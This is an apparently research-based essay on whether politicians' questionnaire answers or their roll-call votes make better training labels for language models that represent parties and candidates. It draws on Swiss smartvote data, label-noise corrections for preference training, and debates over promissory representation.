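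Party averages predicted Swiss legislators' voting positions more accurately than language models did in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026). Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues asked models to place 225 members of the 2015–2019 National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), then compared the answers with positions calculated from 1,000 randomly chosen votes. Their best method, which gave GPT-5 extra information such as committee memberships, was off by a little under 0.6 points on average. Assigning each member their party's average position was off by 0.3.

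This comparison unfairly favours the party averages, because they came from the same votes that the models had to predict, and because the prompt told the models not to rely only on party. But the result shows that members of the same Swiss party differ little in their overall voting positions, so a model of an individual can improve little on a model of the party.

Training a model to hold a political position doesn't guarantee that it votes accordingly. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models for several ideological positions and simulated their choices on bills in Congress. Fine-tuning brought the choices of Phi-2, a small model, close to those of real centrist members, but the model represented right-wing members much less accurately. Neighbouring left-wing positions also became harder to tell apart.

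### Whether statements improve the predictions

Mou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Align Voting Behavior with Public Statements for Legislator Representation Learning*, tested what statements add to votes as training data. They trained a model on roll-call votes in the US Congress and on members' party, state and cosponsored bills. A second version also learned from members' tweets, mainly by predicting which hashtags each member would use.

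| Test | Without hashtag training | With hashtag training |
|---|---|---|
| Other votes in the same Congress | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| Votes in the next Congress, members seen in training | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| Votes in the next Congress, all members | 89.8% | 90.6% |

The first version was already right about 90 percent of the time, so the 0.6 to 1.6 points gained by adding statements amount to between 6 and 17 percent of its errors. Hashtags are a crude kind of stated position, since they rarely refer to a specific bill. A questionnaire answer on the same subject as the vote might help more, but none of these studies included one.

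Speeches added little in the Swiss experiment. GPT-5's average error fell from 0.75 to 0.73 points when it received summaries of a member's speeches, and from 0.61 to 0.60 when it had also seen three example members. In the European Parliament, Kreutner and colleagues replaced the real speeches with artificial ones that argued the opposite. The score of the 70-billion-parameter model fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, probably because the member's party and group already contained much of the information it needed. But simulated votes changed much more often for members of groups at the far left and right than for centrists. For those members, the arguments in the prompt could partly override the position the model was supposed to represent.

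### What a vote leaves out

Developers could turn voting records into training pairs much like those that Stammbach and colleagues made from comments. The prompt would contain a party and a motion, the preferred answer would be the party's vote, and the rejected answer would be the opposite. The Norwegian data alone could provide about 95,000 such pairs, roughly the number of comments in the Swiss training set. But each answer would be a single word, so the model would learn which motions a party supports but not how the party defends its choice.

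A model trained on votes instead of statements would have to make up the reasons for them. In one example from Li, Gong and Jiang, the model correctly predicted that a Republican would vote for a commemorative coin honouring the Marine Corps. It explained that the member respected the armed forces, had many veterans in the district and was following the party's leaders. These reasons are plausible, but the recorded vote doesn't show whether any of them influenced the member. Kreutner and colleagues saw a worse case, in which a model used details from a politician's life to argue for a position the politician had not taken in the vote.

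Votes can also hide differences in what politicians emphasise. Using data from 2018, Mou and colleagues found that Democrats with similar voting records fell into two groups on Twitter. One group frequently posted hashtags such as #goptaxscam and #protectourcare, while the other rarely did. A model trained only on their votes would treat both groups much the same.

A tactical vote can even go against what a politician wants. In 2014 the US Senate voted on whether to take up a bill to raise the federal minimum wage. Mou and colleagues' model without hashtags correctly predicted that Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, would vote no. The version with hashtags predicted yes because he had often tweeted #raisethewage. Mou and colleagues use this example to illustrate that legislators' actions may not match their words.

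But Reid still supported the bill. Senate Democrats' *Roll Call Vote on cloture on MTP to S.2223* records that he changed his vote to no "for procedural reasons" and then asked the Senate to reconsider. The motion had received 54 of the 60 votes it needed, and PBS's *Senate Republicans block Democratic push to raise minimum wage* explains that voting no allowed Reid to call another vote. His tweets, unlike his recorded vote, described his position correctly. A model could learn to predict such switches from a leader's earlier votes and still be wrong about what the leader wants.

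The Swiss Greens are a less extreme case. Language models placed them further to the left than their votes in 2015–2019 did. Yuan and colleagues explain that the Greens often voted closer to the centre to strengthen their alliances with left-leaning centrists. If so, the apparent prediction error may partly reflect what the Greens would do on their own more accurately than their votes do.

Gudiño-Rosero adds that roll-call votes can reflect party discipline and also which matters reach the agenda. A party may care a great deal about a proposal that never gets a vote. A bill that does get a vote may combine several issues. If a bill raises both pensions and the sales tax, a member who wants higher pensions but opposes the tax increase cannot record both views with a yes or a no. With enough votes, a model might separate such preferences, but only if parliament also votes on the issues in other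 combinations.

Describing votes to a model is also hard. One proposal in Kreutner and colleagues' data was titled only "Driving licenses". The full legal documents were too long for the models used, and official summaries mostly gave the proposals' advantages, so the researchers used politicians' speeches instead. Chen and colleagues avoided persuasive language by including only the part of a motion that proposes an action.

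### Most candidates have no voting record

The lack of voting records is a bigger obstacle for a model of Swiss candidates. Only 192 of the more than 4,900 candidates who answered the smartvote questionnaire in 2023 won seats in the National Council. Some others sat in the Council of States or had a record from an earlier term, but most of the candidates in the training data have never voted in the federal parliament.

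The problem is that members of the same party usually vote alike, not that there are too few votes. The sample of 1,000 votes that Yuan and colleagues used would contain up to 200,000 individual choices in a full council, but these choices represent far fewer independent opinions than 200,000 answers from thousands of candidates.

Data that contain both an answer and a vote on the same matter are much scarcer. Schwarz and colleagues found a matching vote for about one question in four. If the same were true of smartvote's 75 questions in 2023, the 192 elected members would produce about 3,600 pairs, or one for every hundred questionnaire answers. That may be enough to estimate how often each large party departs from its answers, but probably not to learn how an individual member departs from theirs.

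The candidates without voting records also differ from those who won. A party that wins no seats is missing from the data, and a new party has no earlier votes. Chen and colleagues faced the second problem with the Dutch party NSC, which was founded partway through the period they studied. They used the earlier votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt, as the party's votes, so one politician's record represented everyone who later joined.

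Statements and party membership can partly make up for missing voting records. Mou and colleagues removed the legislative histories of some members of Congress, and their model still predicted votes more accurately than the best earlier method did with full data. They could check those predictions against the members' real votes, but losing candidates have no voting record to check predictions against.

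### When behaviour is the worse guide

Social media companies have much more data on behaviour than parliaments do, and their experience is a reason not to treat behaviour as a truer signal than statements. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, likes and shares relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from people's choices.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking gave more prominence to emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and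 hostility, but it might also have shown them fewer opposing views.

Later work on feeds has similar findings. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports that X (formerly Twitter) still put engagement first and showed people more of what they hated. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. Participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much, which suggests that a feed can ignore some of what people click on without becoming less pleasant to use.

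Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offer a theoretical explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, users have considered preferences but sometimes act on impulse. The platform's only goal is to make users happy, but it observes only their behaviour. If someone scrolls for an hour, the posts may have been worth the time or just hard to stop reading. The platform can't distinguish these cases by time spent alone, so even well-meaning optimisation can make users worse off.

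A roll-call vote is more deliberate than a click, and members of parliament have to answer for it in public. But both depend on the circumstances of the choice as well as on what the person wants. Impulse and the design of the feed affect clicks, while the party line and the wording of the bill affect votes.

Engagement data would be a particularly poor substitute for votes in a model of a political party. Shares of politicians' posts are easy to collect, but they record the behaviour of the audience rather than the politicians. A model trained on the most-shared posts would probably learn the party's angriest messages, even if its candidates had written milder things on smartvote and its members had voted for compromises.

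## How the gap changes what a model learns

A politician's questionnaire answer usually predicts the later vote well, but not when the politician disagrees with the party. In the Swiss data, predicting that all members would vote with their party would have been right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for predictions from their own answers. A model rewarded for predicting votes would therefore learn to ignore disagreement within parties, which is the main information that candidates' answers add to a party programme. A model trained on the answers instead would be wrong about votes most often for centrist and governing parties.

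### Predicting a vote from the answer or the party line

Machine learning researchers call labels noisy if some of them are incorrect. Questionnaire answers are noisy labels for a model that has to predict votes, even if the politicians answered sincerely. For a model of politicians' convictions, votes may be noisier labels than questionnaire answers.

Two Swiss figures are enough for a rough estimate. Fivaz and colleagues found that 86.3 percent of votes matched the member's answer. Schwarz and colleagues found that members whose answer contradicted the party line adopted the party's position in about two thirds of cases, while the others rarely changed theirs. Neither study gives an exact rate for the others, but 5 percent fits the regression in the first study. If q is the share of answers that contradict the party line, then

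0.863 = (1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 1/3

The first term covers members who agreed with their party, and the second covers dissenters, who kept to their answer a third of the time. The equation gives q = 0.14, so about 14 percent of answers were out of line. The party line predicts the votes of members who agreed with it exactly as well as their own answers do. For dissenters, it is right in two thirds of cases instead of one third:

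0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 2/3 = 0.91

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed 5 percent:

| Assumed mismatch rate among members who agreed with the party line | Answers out of line | Own answer predicts the vote | Party line predicts the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 14% | 86.3% | 91.0% |
| 8% | 10% | 86.3% | 89.5% |

The party line is the better predictor in every row because dissenters follow it more than half the time. If they followed it half the time, the two predictions would be equally good.

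The inputs come from analyses that treat abstentions differently. Schwarz and colleagues count them as mismatches, while Fivaz and colleagues leave them out. If abstentions count as mismatches, the figures in the middle row become 18 percent for answers out of line, 84 percent for the member's own answer and 90 percent for the party line. "Two thirds" is also rounded, and if the actual figure were 60 percent, the party line's advantage would shrink from almost five points to about three.

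A more serious problem is that nobody knows the party line until the group votes, so nobody could have used it to reach the 91 percent before the election. A developer could substitute the majority answer among the party's elected members. By the same arithmetic, it would have to match the later party line in about 94 percent of cases just to do as well as the members' own answers. When a group reverses its majority answer, the substitute is wrong about nearly everyone in it.

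The 14 percent also includes such reversals, because everyone who had answered with the old majority then counts as out of line. Real disagreement within a party therefore accounts for a smaller share of answers, but neither study separates reversals from disagreement.

### Mismatches with a pattern

The simplest kind of label noise is symmetric, meaning that every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with enough data, a learner can ignore this noise and still find the right answer, because the correct label remains the most common one in every kind of case.

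The Swiss mismatches differ from this because they depend mostly on who answered, how firmly, and what the party later decided. Firm answers failed to match the vote in 8 percent of cases and mild ones in 34 percent. In the estimate above, the rate is 5 percent for members who agreed with the party line and 67 percent for dissenters. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes noise that depends only on the correct label from noise that also depends on the individual case. The first type would explain very little here, since the mismatch rate is similar for both votes. Among members who voted yes, 11 percent had answered no, and among those who voted no, 16 percent had answered yes.

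Zhu and colleagues measure how much a noisy label reveals in a given case. For yes-or-no questions, their measure is

signal = max { (A − ½) ÷ (V − ½), 0 }

where A is the probability of a yes answer and V the probability of a yes vote. For a member who ticked Yes and whose party agrees, A is 1 and V is 0.95, so the signal is about 1.1. For a dissenter who ticked Yes, V is only one third. The fraction is then negative and the signal is 0.

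They prove that when the signal is zero, no method that learns from noisy labels alone can guarantee the right prediction, however many labels it has. When the signal is strong, ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy. More questionnaires would therefore not teach a model how dissenters vote. The model would need votes, or other information about when party groups override their members.

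### Noise correction and minority views

Developers who know that their labels are noisy can change the training method, and several methods exist for preference optimization. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the usual share of wrong labels in preference data at 20 to 40 percent. By that standard, Swiss questionnaire answers are fairly clean labels for votes. Their corrected loss is

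L = −log [ (e^Δ + a) ÷ (e^Δ + 1) ], with a = η ÷ (1 − η)

Here Δ measures how strongly the model favours the text marked as preferred, and η is the assumed share of wrong labels. With η = 0.137, the Swiss mismatch rate, a is 0.16. If the model strongly favours the rejected text, with Δ = −3, the ordinary loss (a = 0) corrects it with 95 percent of its maximum force and the new loss with 19 percent, which keeps the model from learning annotators' mistakes.

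The correction would also keep the model from learning minority views. If an SVP candidate supports higher subsidies, the comment contradicts most of what the model has learned about the SVP, and the loss treats it as a labelling mistake. In one respect the correction is also too weak for predicting votes, because Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but dissenters' answers mispredict the vote two thirds of the time.

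Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption of a single error rate. Each pair has its own probability ε that someone has swapped the labels, and the strength of the correction is

weight = (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε) p ÷ [ (1 − 2ε) p + ε ]

where p is the probability the model currently gives to the label being right. At p = 0.5, ordinary preference training has a weight of 0.5. A member in line with the party (ε = 0.05) has a weight of 0.45, and a dissenter (ε = 2/3) has one of −0.17. The minus sign means that the model learns the opposite of the label. If a Social Democrat declared support for new nuclear plants, training would make the model more likely to predict a vote against them. That is a reasonable forecast and a false account of what the politician said.

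The method would also need to estimate ε from other features. Xu and colleagues use the length of the texts, how predictable they are and how clearly the model prefers one of them. These features may reveal a tired annotator but not party discipline.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to labels that are probably wrong. The method is a poor fit for the Swiss data, where Fivaz and colleagues found hardly any difference in reliability between members of the same party. A candidate who often disagrees with party colleagues could look like an unreliable annotator.

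### What party labels average away

Stammbach and colleagues trained their model on comments from many individual candidates, but the prompt names only each candidate's party. Suppose that 86 percent of SP candidates support a proposal and 14 percent oppose it, and that the SVP is split the other way. If the training program draws one comment from each party at random, the SP comment is favourable and the SVP comment critical in 74 percent of pairs. Both comments take the same side in 24 percent, and the positions are reversed in the remaining 2 percent. Training therefore pushes the SP model towards support 37 times as often as towards opposition.

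A party-conditioned model would then nearly always give the majority view, which may help it predict votes. A perfect digital twin of a dissenting member would repeat the dissent and be wrong about the vote in two thirds of those cases, while the party model would usually be right, even without training on votes. Dissent is a small problem for the party model compared with a party that declares one position and votes for another, because most of the training comments then contradict the vote.

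The loss of dissent is a defect for pluralistic alignment. A distributionally pluralistic model of the SP should oppose the proposal 14 percent of the time, and an Overton-style answer should mention that some Social Democrats object. Differences within parties are modest but real. Elected members of the same party averaged 88.6 with one another on the 100-point agreement scale in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*.

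Adding more personal details to the prompt might preserve these differences. Stammbach and colleagues report that adding canton, age and gender didn't work in preliminary experiments with another model and training method, though they suspect it might work with their newer setup. The digital twins avoid the problem by using a separate model for each person, but they have only 48 answers per person.

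Their developers and *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* both merged the four answer options into yes and no. When a model predicts a vote from the answer alone, its best single guess stays the same, because a mild yes still leads to a yes vote more often than not. But the model can no longer learn that this guess is much safer after a firm yes than after a mild one.

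Merging firm and mild answers loses more information when the answer contradicts the party line. In Fivaz and colleagues' model, the odds of an answer matching the vote are 3.5 times as high for firm answers as for mild ones. If half of the dissenting answers were mild, about 20 percent of mild dissenters and 47 percent of firm ones would have voted as they answered. These figures are rough, since neither study reports how many dissenting answers were mild. But they suggest that a model trained on the original four options could identify which members might defy their party, but not if the answers were merged.

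### Errors that fall on the centre and on governments

A model that reproduced every questionnaire answer perfectly would make no errors on a test of held-out answers, but it would still be wrong about 7 percent of the Swiss Social Democrats' votes and 24 percent of the Christian Democrats'. In the Netherlands, it would be wrong about 18 percent of the opposition parties' votes and 49 percent of the governing parties'.

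Imperfect models add their own errors. The best digital twins reproduced 74 percent of the Swiss answers. If their mistakes were unrelated to whether members later kept to their answers, a twin with that accuracy would correctly predict 71 percent of a Social Democrat's votes and 62 percent of a Christian Democrat's. The true gap between the two parties is probably wider, because the twins of left-wing politicians were also the most accurate on the questionnaire.

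*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows how a fairness check can miss such differences. In one example, all the labels for group A are correct and a quarter of those for group B are wrong. The classifier must find the same share of positive cases in both groups. Judged by the labels, it finds half in each, but it actually finds half in group A and two thirds in group B. Similarly, a developer who adjusts a model until it is equally accurate for all parties on questionnaire answers could end up with very unequal accuracy on votes, and might reduce accuracy for one party in the process.

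Label errors are also harder to correct for small parties. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested methods designed for noisy labels on images divided into a large and a small group. The models' confidence remained a fair guide to their accuracy for the large group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but it became less reliable for the small group even at low error rates. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a theoretical reason: rare cases have too few labels for a correction to work reliably. Neither study is about politics, but this reason applies at least as much to a party with two seats as to a rare image.

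Balancing the arguments in the training text is worthwhile, though it won't close the gap between answers and votes. Berdoz and colleagues replaced the neutral arguments in their first training stage with one-sided ones. Progressive arguments made the twins of right-wing candidates much less accurate, and conservative arguments made the twins of left-wing candidates less accurate, but by a smaller amount. Neither consistently improved the twins of candidates on the side it favoured.

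### Labels, weights and roles

The easiest remedy is to state which kind of position an answer describes. A chatbot could report that most of a party's candidates rejected new nuclear plants in 2023 and that its parliamentary group voted to allow them in 2026. To do this reliably, it should look up the candidates' answers and the votes in a database instead of reconstructing them from training. The user can then see any contradiction and judge it. This approach preserves dissent and doesn't require anyone to decide which record is the true one. But it can't predict anything, and about three out of four questions would have no matching vote to report.

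Weighting answers by firmness needs only data that smartvote already has. On smartvote's scale, a firm Yes is twice as far from the midpoint as a mild one, but the difference appears larger when answers are compared with votes. The odds that an answer matches the vote are about 12 to 1 for a firm answer and about 2 to 1 for a mild one. On the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses, a firm answer is therefore worth almost four times as much as a mild one.

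A developer could build this into preference training with soft labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes one such method, cDPO, which uses the noise rate to turn a right-or-wrong label into a probability. With separate rates, a firm answer would count as 92 percent certain and a mild one as 66 percent. These rates come from votes between 2003 and 2009, before smartvote's formula rewarded mild answers, so developers would have to estimate them again with newer votes.

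A model for the Netherlands should take as input whether the party governs and whether the opposition made the proposal. Since parties state their positions before the coalition forms, the model would have to give two forecasts for each party, one for government and one for opposition. The Dutch data cover only one cabinet, which is too little to learn the effect of these inputs. In Switzerland, where the largest parties all govern, the inputs would be of little use.

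### A few votes to correct many answers

The most ambitious remedy uses the votes of elected members to correct everyone else's answers. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) develops a method for this kind of data and tries it on chest X-rays. Software had extracted labels for a large set of images from medical records, and experts had checked the labels for a small set. The method uses the small set to estimate how often the extracted labels are wrong, then uses these error rates to correct the large set. It sends doubtful cases to an expert or gives them provisional labels.

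The correction relies on an equation that, in terms of votes, reads

share of yes answers = (1 − r₁ − r₂) × share of yes votes + r₂

where r₁ is the share of yes voters who had answered no, and r₂ the share of no voters who had answered yes. With the Swiss rates of 11 and 16 percent, a developer should predict a yes vote only if at least 53 percent of comparable answers were yes. This is such a small change from 50 percent that it would hardly ever matter. A useful correction would need separate rates for different parties, topics and degrees of firmness.

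Zhu, Zhang and Ren also require r₁ + r₂ to be below 1 in every kind of case, not just on average. For Dutch governing parties, whose answers matched their votes 51 percent of the time, the sum would be about 0.98 if both errors were equally common. The share of yes votes is then multiplied by only 0.02, so the answers give almost no information about the votes. For Swiss dissenters the sum is above 1, which violates the requirement.

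The checked cases must also resemble the unchecked ones, and here the analogy with X-rays is weakest. A hospital can choose which images its experts check, but candidates get a voting record only if voters elect them, and voters don't choose at random. A party without seats has no voting records from which to estimate the rates.

Even so, the available votes would make a good test of a model trained on the 2023 answers and comments. A developer could compare its predictions with two simple rules, one that follows each member's own answer and one that follows the party's majority answer. Without these comparisons, an accuracy of 85 percent would look impressive even though the first rule might do better. The 2023 questionnaire might provide roughly 3,600 pairs of answers and votes, including some 500 in which the member's answer differs from the party's majority answer. That is enough to test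 whether a model can predict dissenters' votes better than by assuming they all vote with the party. But all 500 would come from fewer than 20 bills, so a single unusual bill could change the result.

The developer should report the results by party and show dissenters separately, because a model that always predicts the party line would do well on average but be wrong about every member who defied it. Fivaz and colleagues also suggest comparing answers and votes across whole policy areas, such as environmental protection, instead of one question at a time. Rejecting one badly written climate bill would then count less against a party that supported five others. Researchers could also use questions that never came to a vote.

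### Promises, forecasts and convictions

Whether this correction is desirable depends on what the model is for. Both Swiss studies start from promissory representation, an idea from Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003). In this view, voters choose candidates for what they say they will do, and the candidates then have a duty to try to do it. Schwarz and colleagues add that representatives may adapt when conditions change, as long as they didn't lie.

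A chatbot that gives voting advice has reason to use politicians' stated positions, because voters can hold politicians to their promises. If the chatbot silently replaced those promises with predicted votes, its advice might match later votes more often, but voters would no longer notice when a politician broke a promise. A party known for giving up its positions would also have less reason to stop, since the chatbot's advice would already account for it. The chatbot should still show past votes, so that voters can judge how likely politicians are to keep their promises.

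Politicians don't always accept this standard. In 2006 Germany's vice-chancellor, Franz Müntefering, complained that it was unfair to judge the governing coalition by what its parties had said in the campaign. He had a point, because neither party had told voters what it would do if it had to govern with the other. Two incompatible sets of promises also wouldn't help much if a voter mainly wants to know which laws will pass. A forecast based on votes is the better target for that voter, and for a journalist or an interest group counting votes before a debate.

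A stated position can be useful in an overview of policy arguments without being a promise or predicting a vote. A losing candidate's objection may be the best one available, even if the candidate's party never votes accordingly. Stated positions are also useful for a model that helps opponents look for a compromise, because that task requires information about what people want and why, and voting records mostly show what they settled for. Deleting dissent to improve forecasts would remove some of the most useful material for both tasks.

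Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question the assumption that there is one set of preferences for a model to find. They argue that preferences represent human values inadequately, and that developers should align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. For political models, this would make finding a politician's "real" position less important. A public information service, for example, might have to report a politician's statements and votes separately, while a party could tell its own campaign chatbot to defend the programme.

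The measurements are still needed under this argument, because people can only agree on a standard for a voting advice chatbot if they know how often answers and votes differ, and for which parties. The argument also leaves open what a digital twin should do when it votes for someone, since the person's own wishes are the reason for having a twin.

### How far this applies to ordinary people

Ordinary people's stated values probably predict their behaviour less well than politicians' answers predict their votes. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. Fivaz and colleagues' counts imply a correlation of 0.73 between Swiss members' answers and votes. On a question that divides people evenly, a correlation of 0.38 means about 69 percent act as they answered, compared with 86 percent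 for 0.73.

Part of this difference comes from what researchers asked. Many of the studies compared a general attitude with one specific act, whereas the Swiss researchers matched each vote with a question on the same proposal. In the few studies in Kraus's review that compared both approaches, attitudes towards the act itself had a correlation of 0.54 with behaviour, and general attitudes had a correlation of 0.13. A model trained on broad value statements will therefore probably predict particular decisions badly.

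The effect of firmness does seem to hold for citizens as well as politicians. Kraus found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them. Glasman and Albarracín (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* about attitudes that are stable and come to mind easily. It therefore makes sense to ask both groups how sure they are and to keep their answers in the training data.

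A developer can see from public records when a politician has followed the party line over their own stated position, but most people depart from their stated values for reasons that nobody records, such as habit or a lack of time or money. Someone who believes in buying organic food but can't afford it will look, in purchase data, like someone who doesn't care. Training on behaviour could therefore misrepresent poorer people more than richer ones, much as training on answers misrepresents the votes of centrist parties.

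Some apparent gaps between what people say and what they do may also come from inconsistent answers. Berdoz and colleagues note that the same person might answer a question differently on another day. Researchers could measure this by asking people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart. If one answer in ten changed, a model that had learned the first set perfectly would match only 90 percent of the second, before its predictions were ever compared with behavior.
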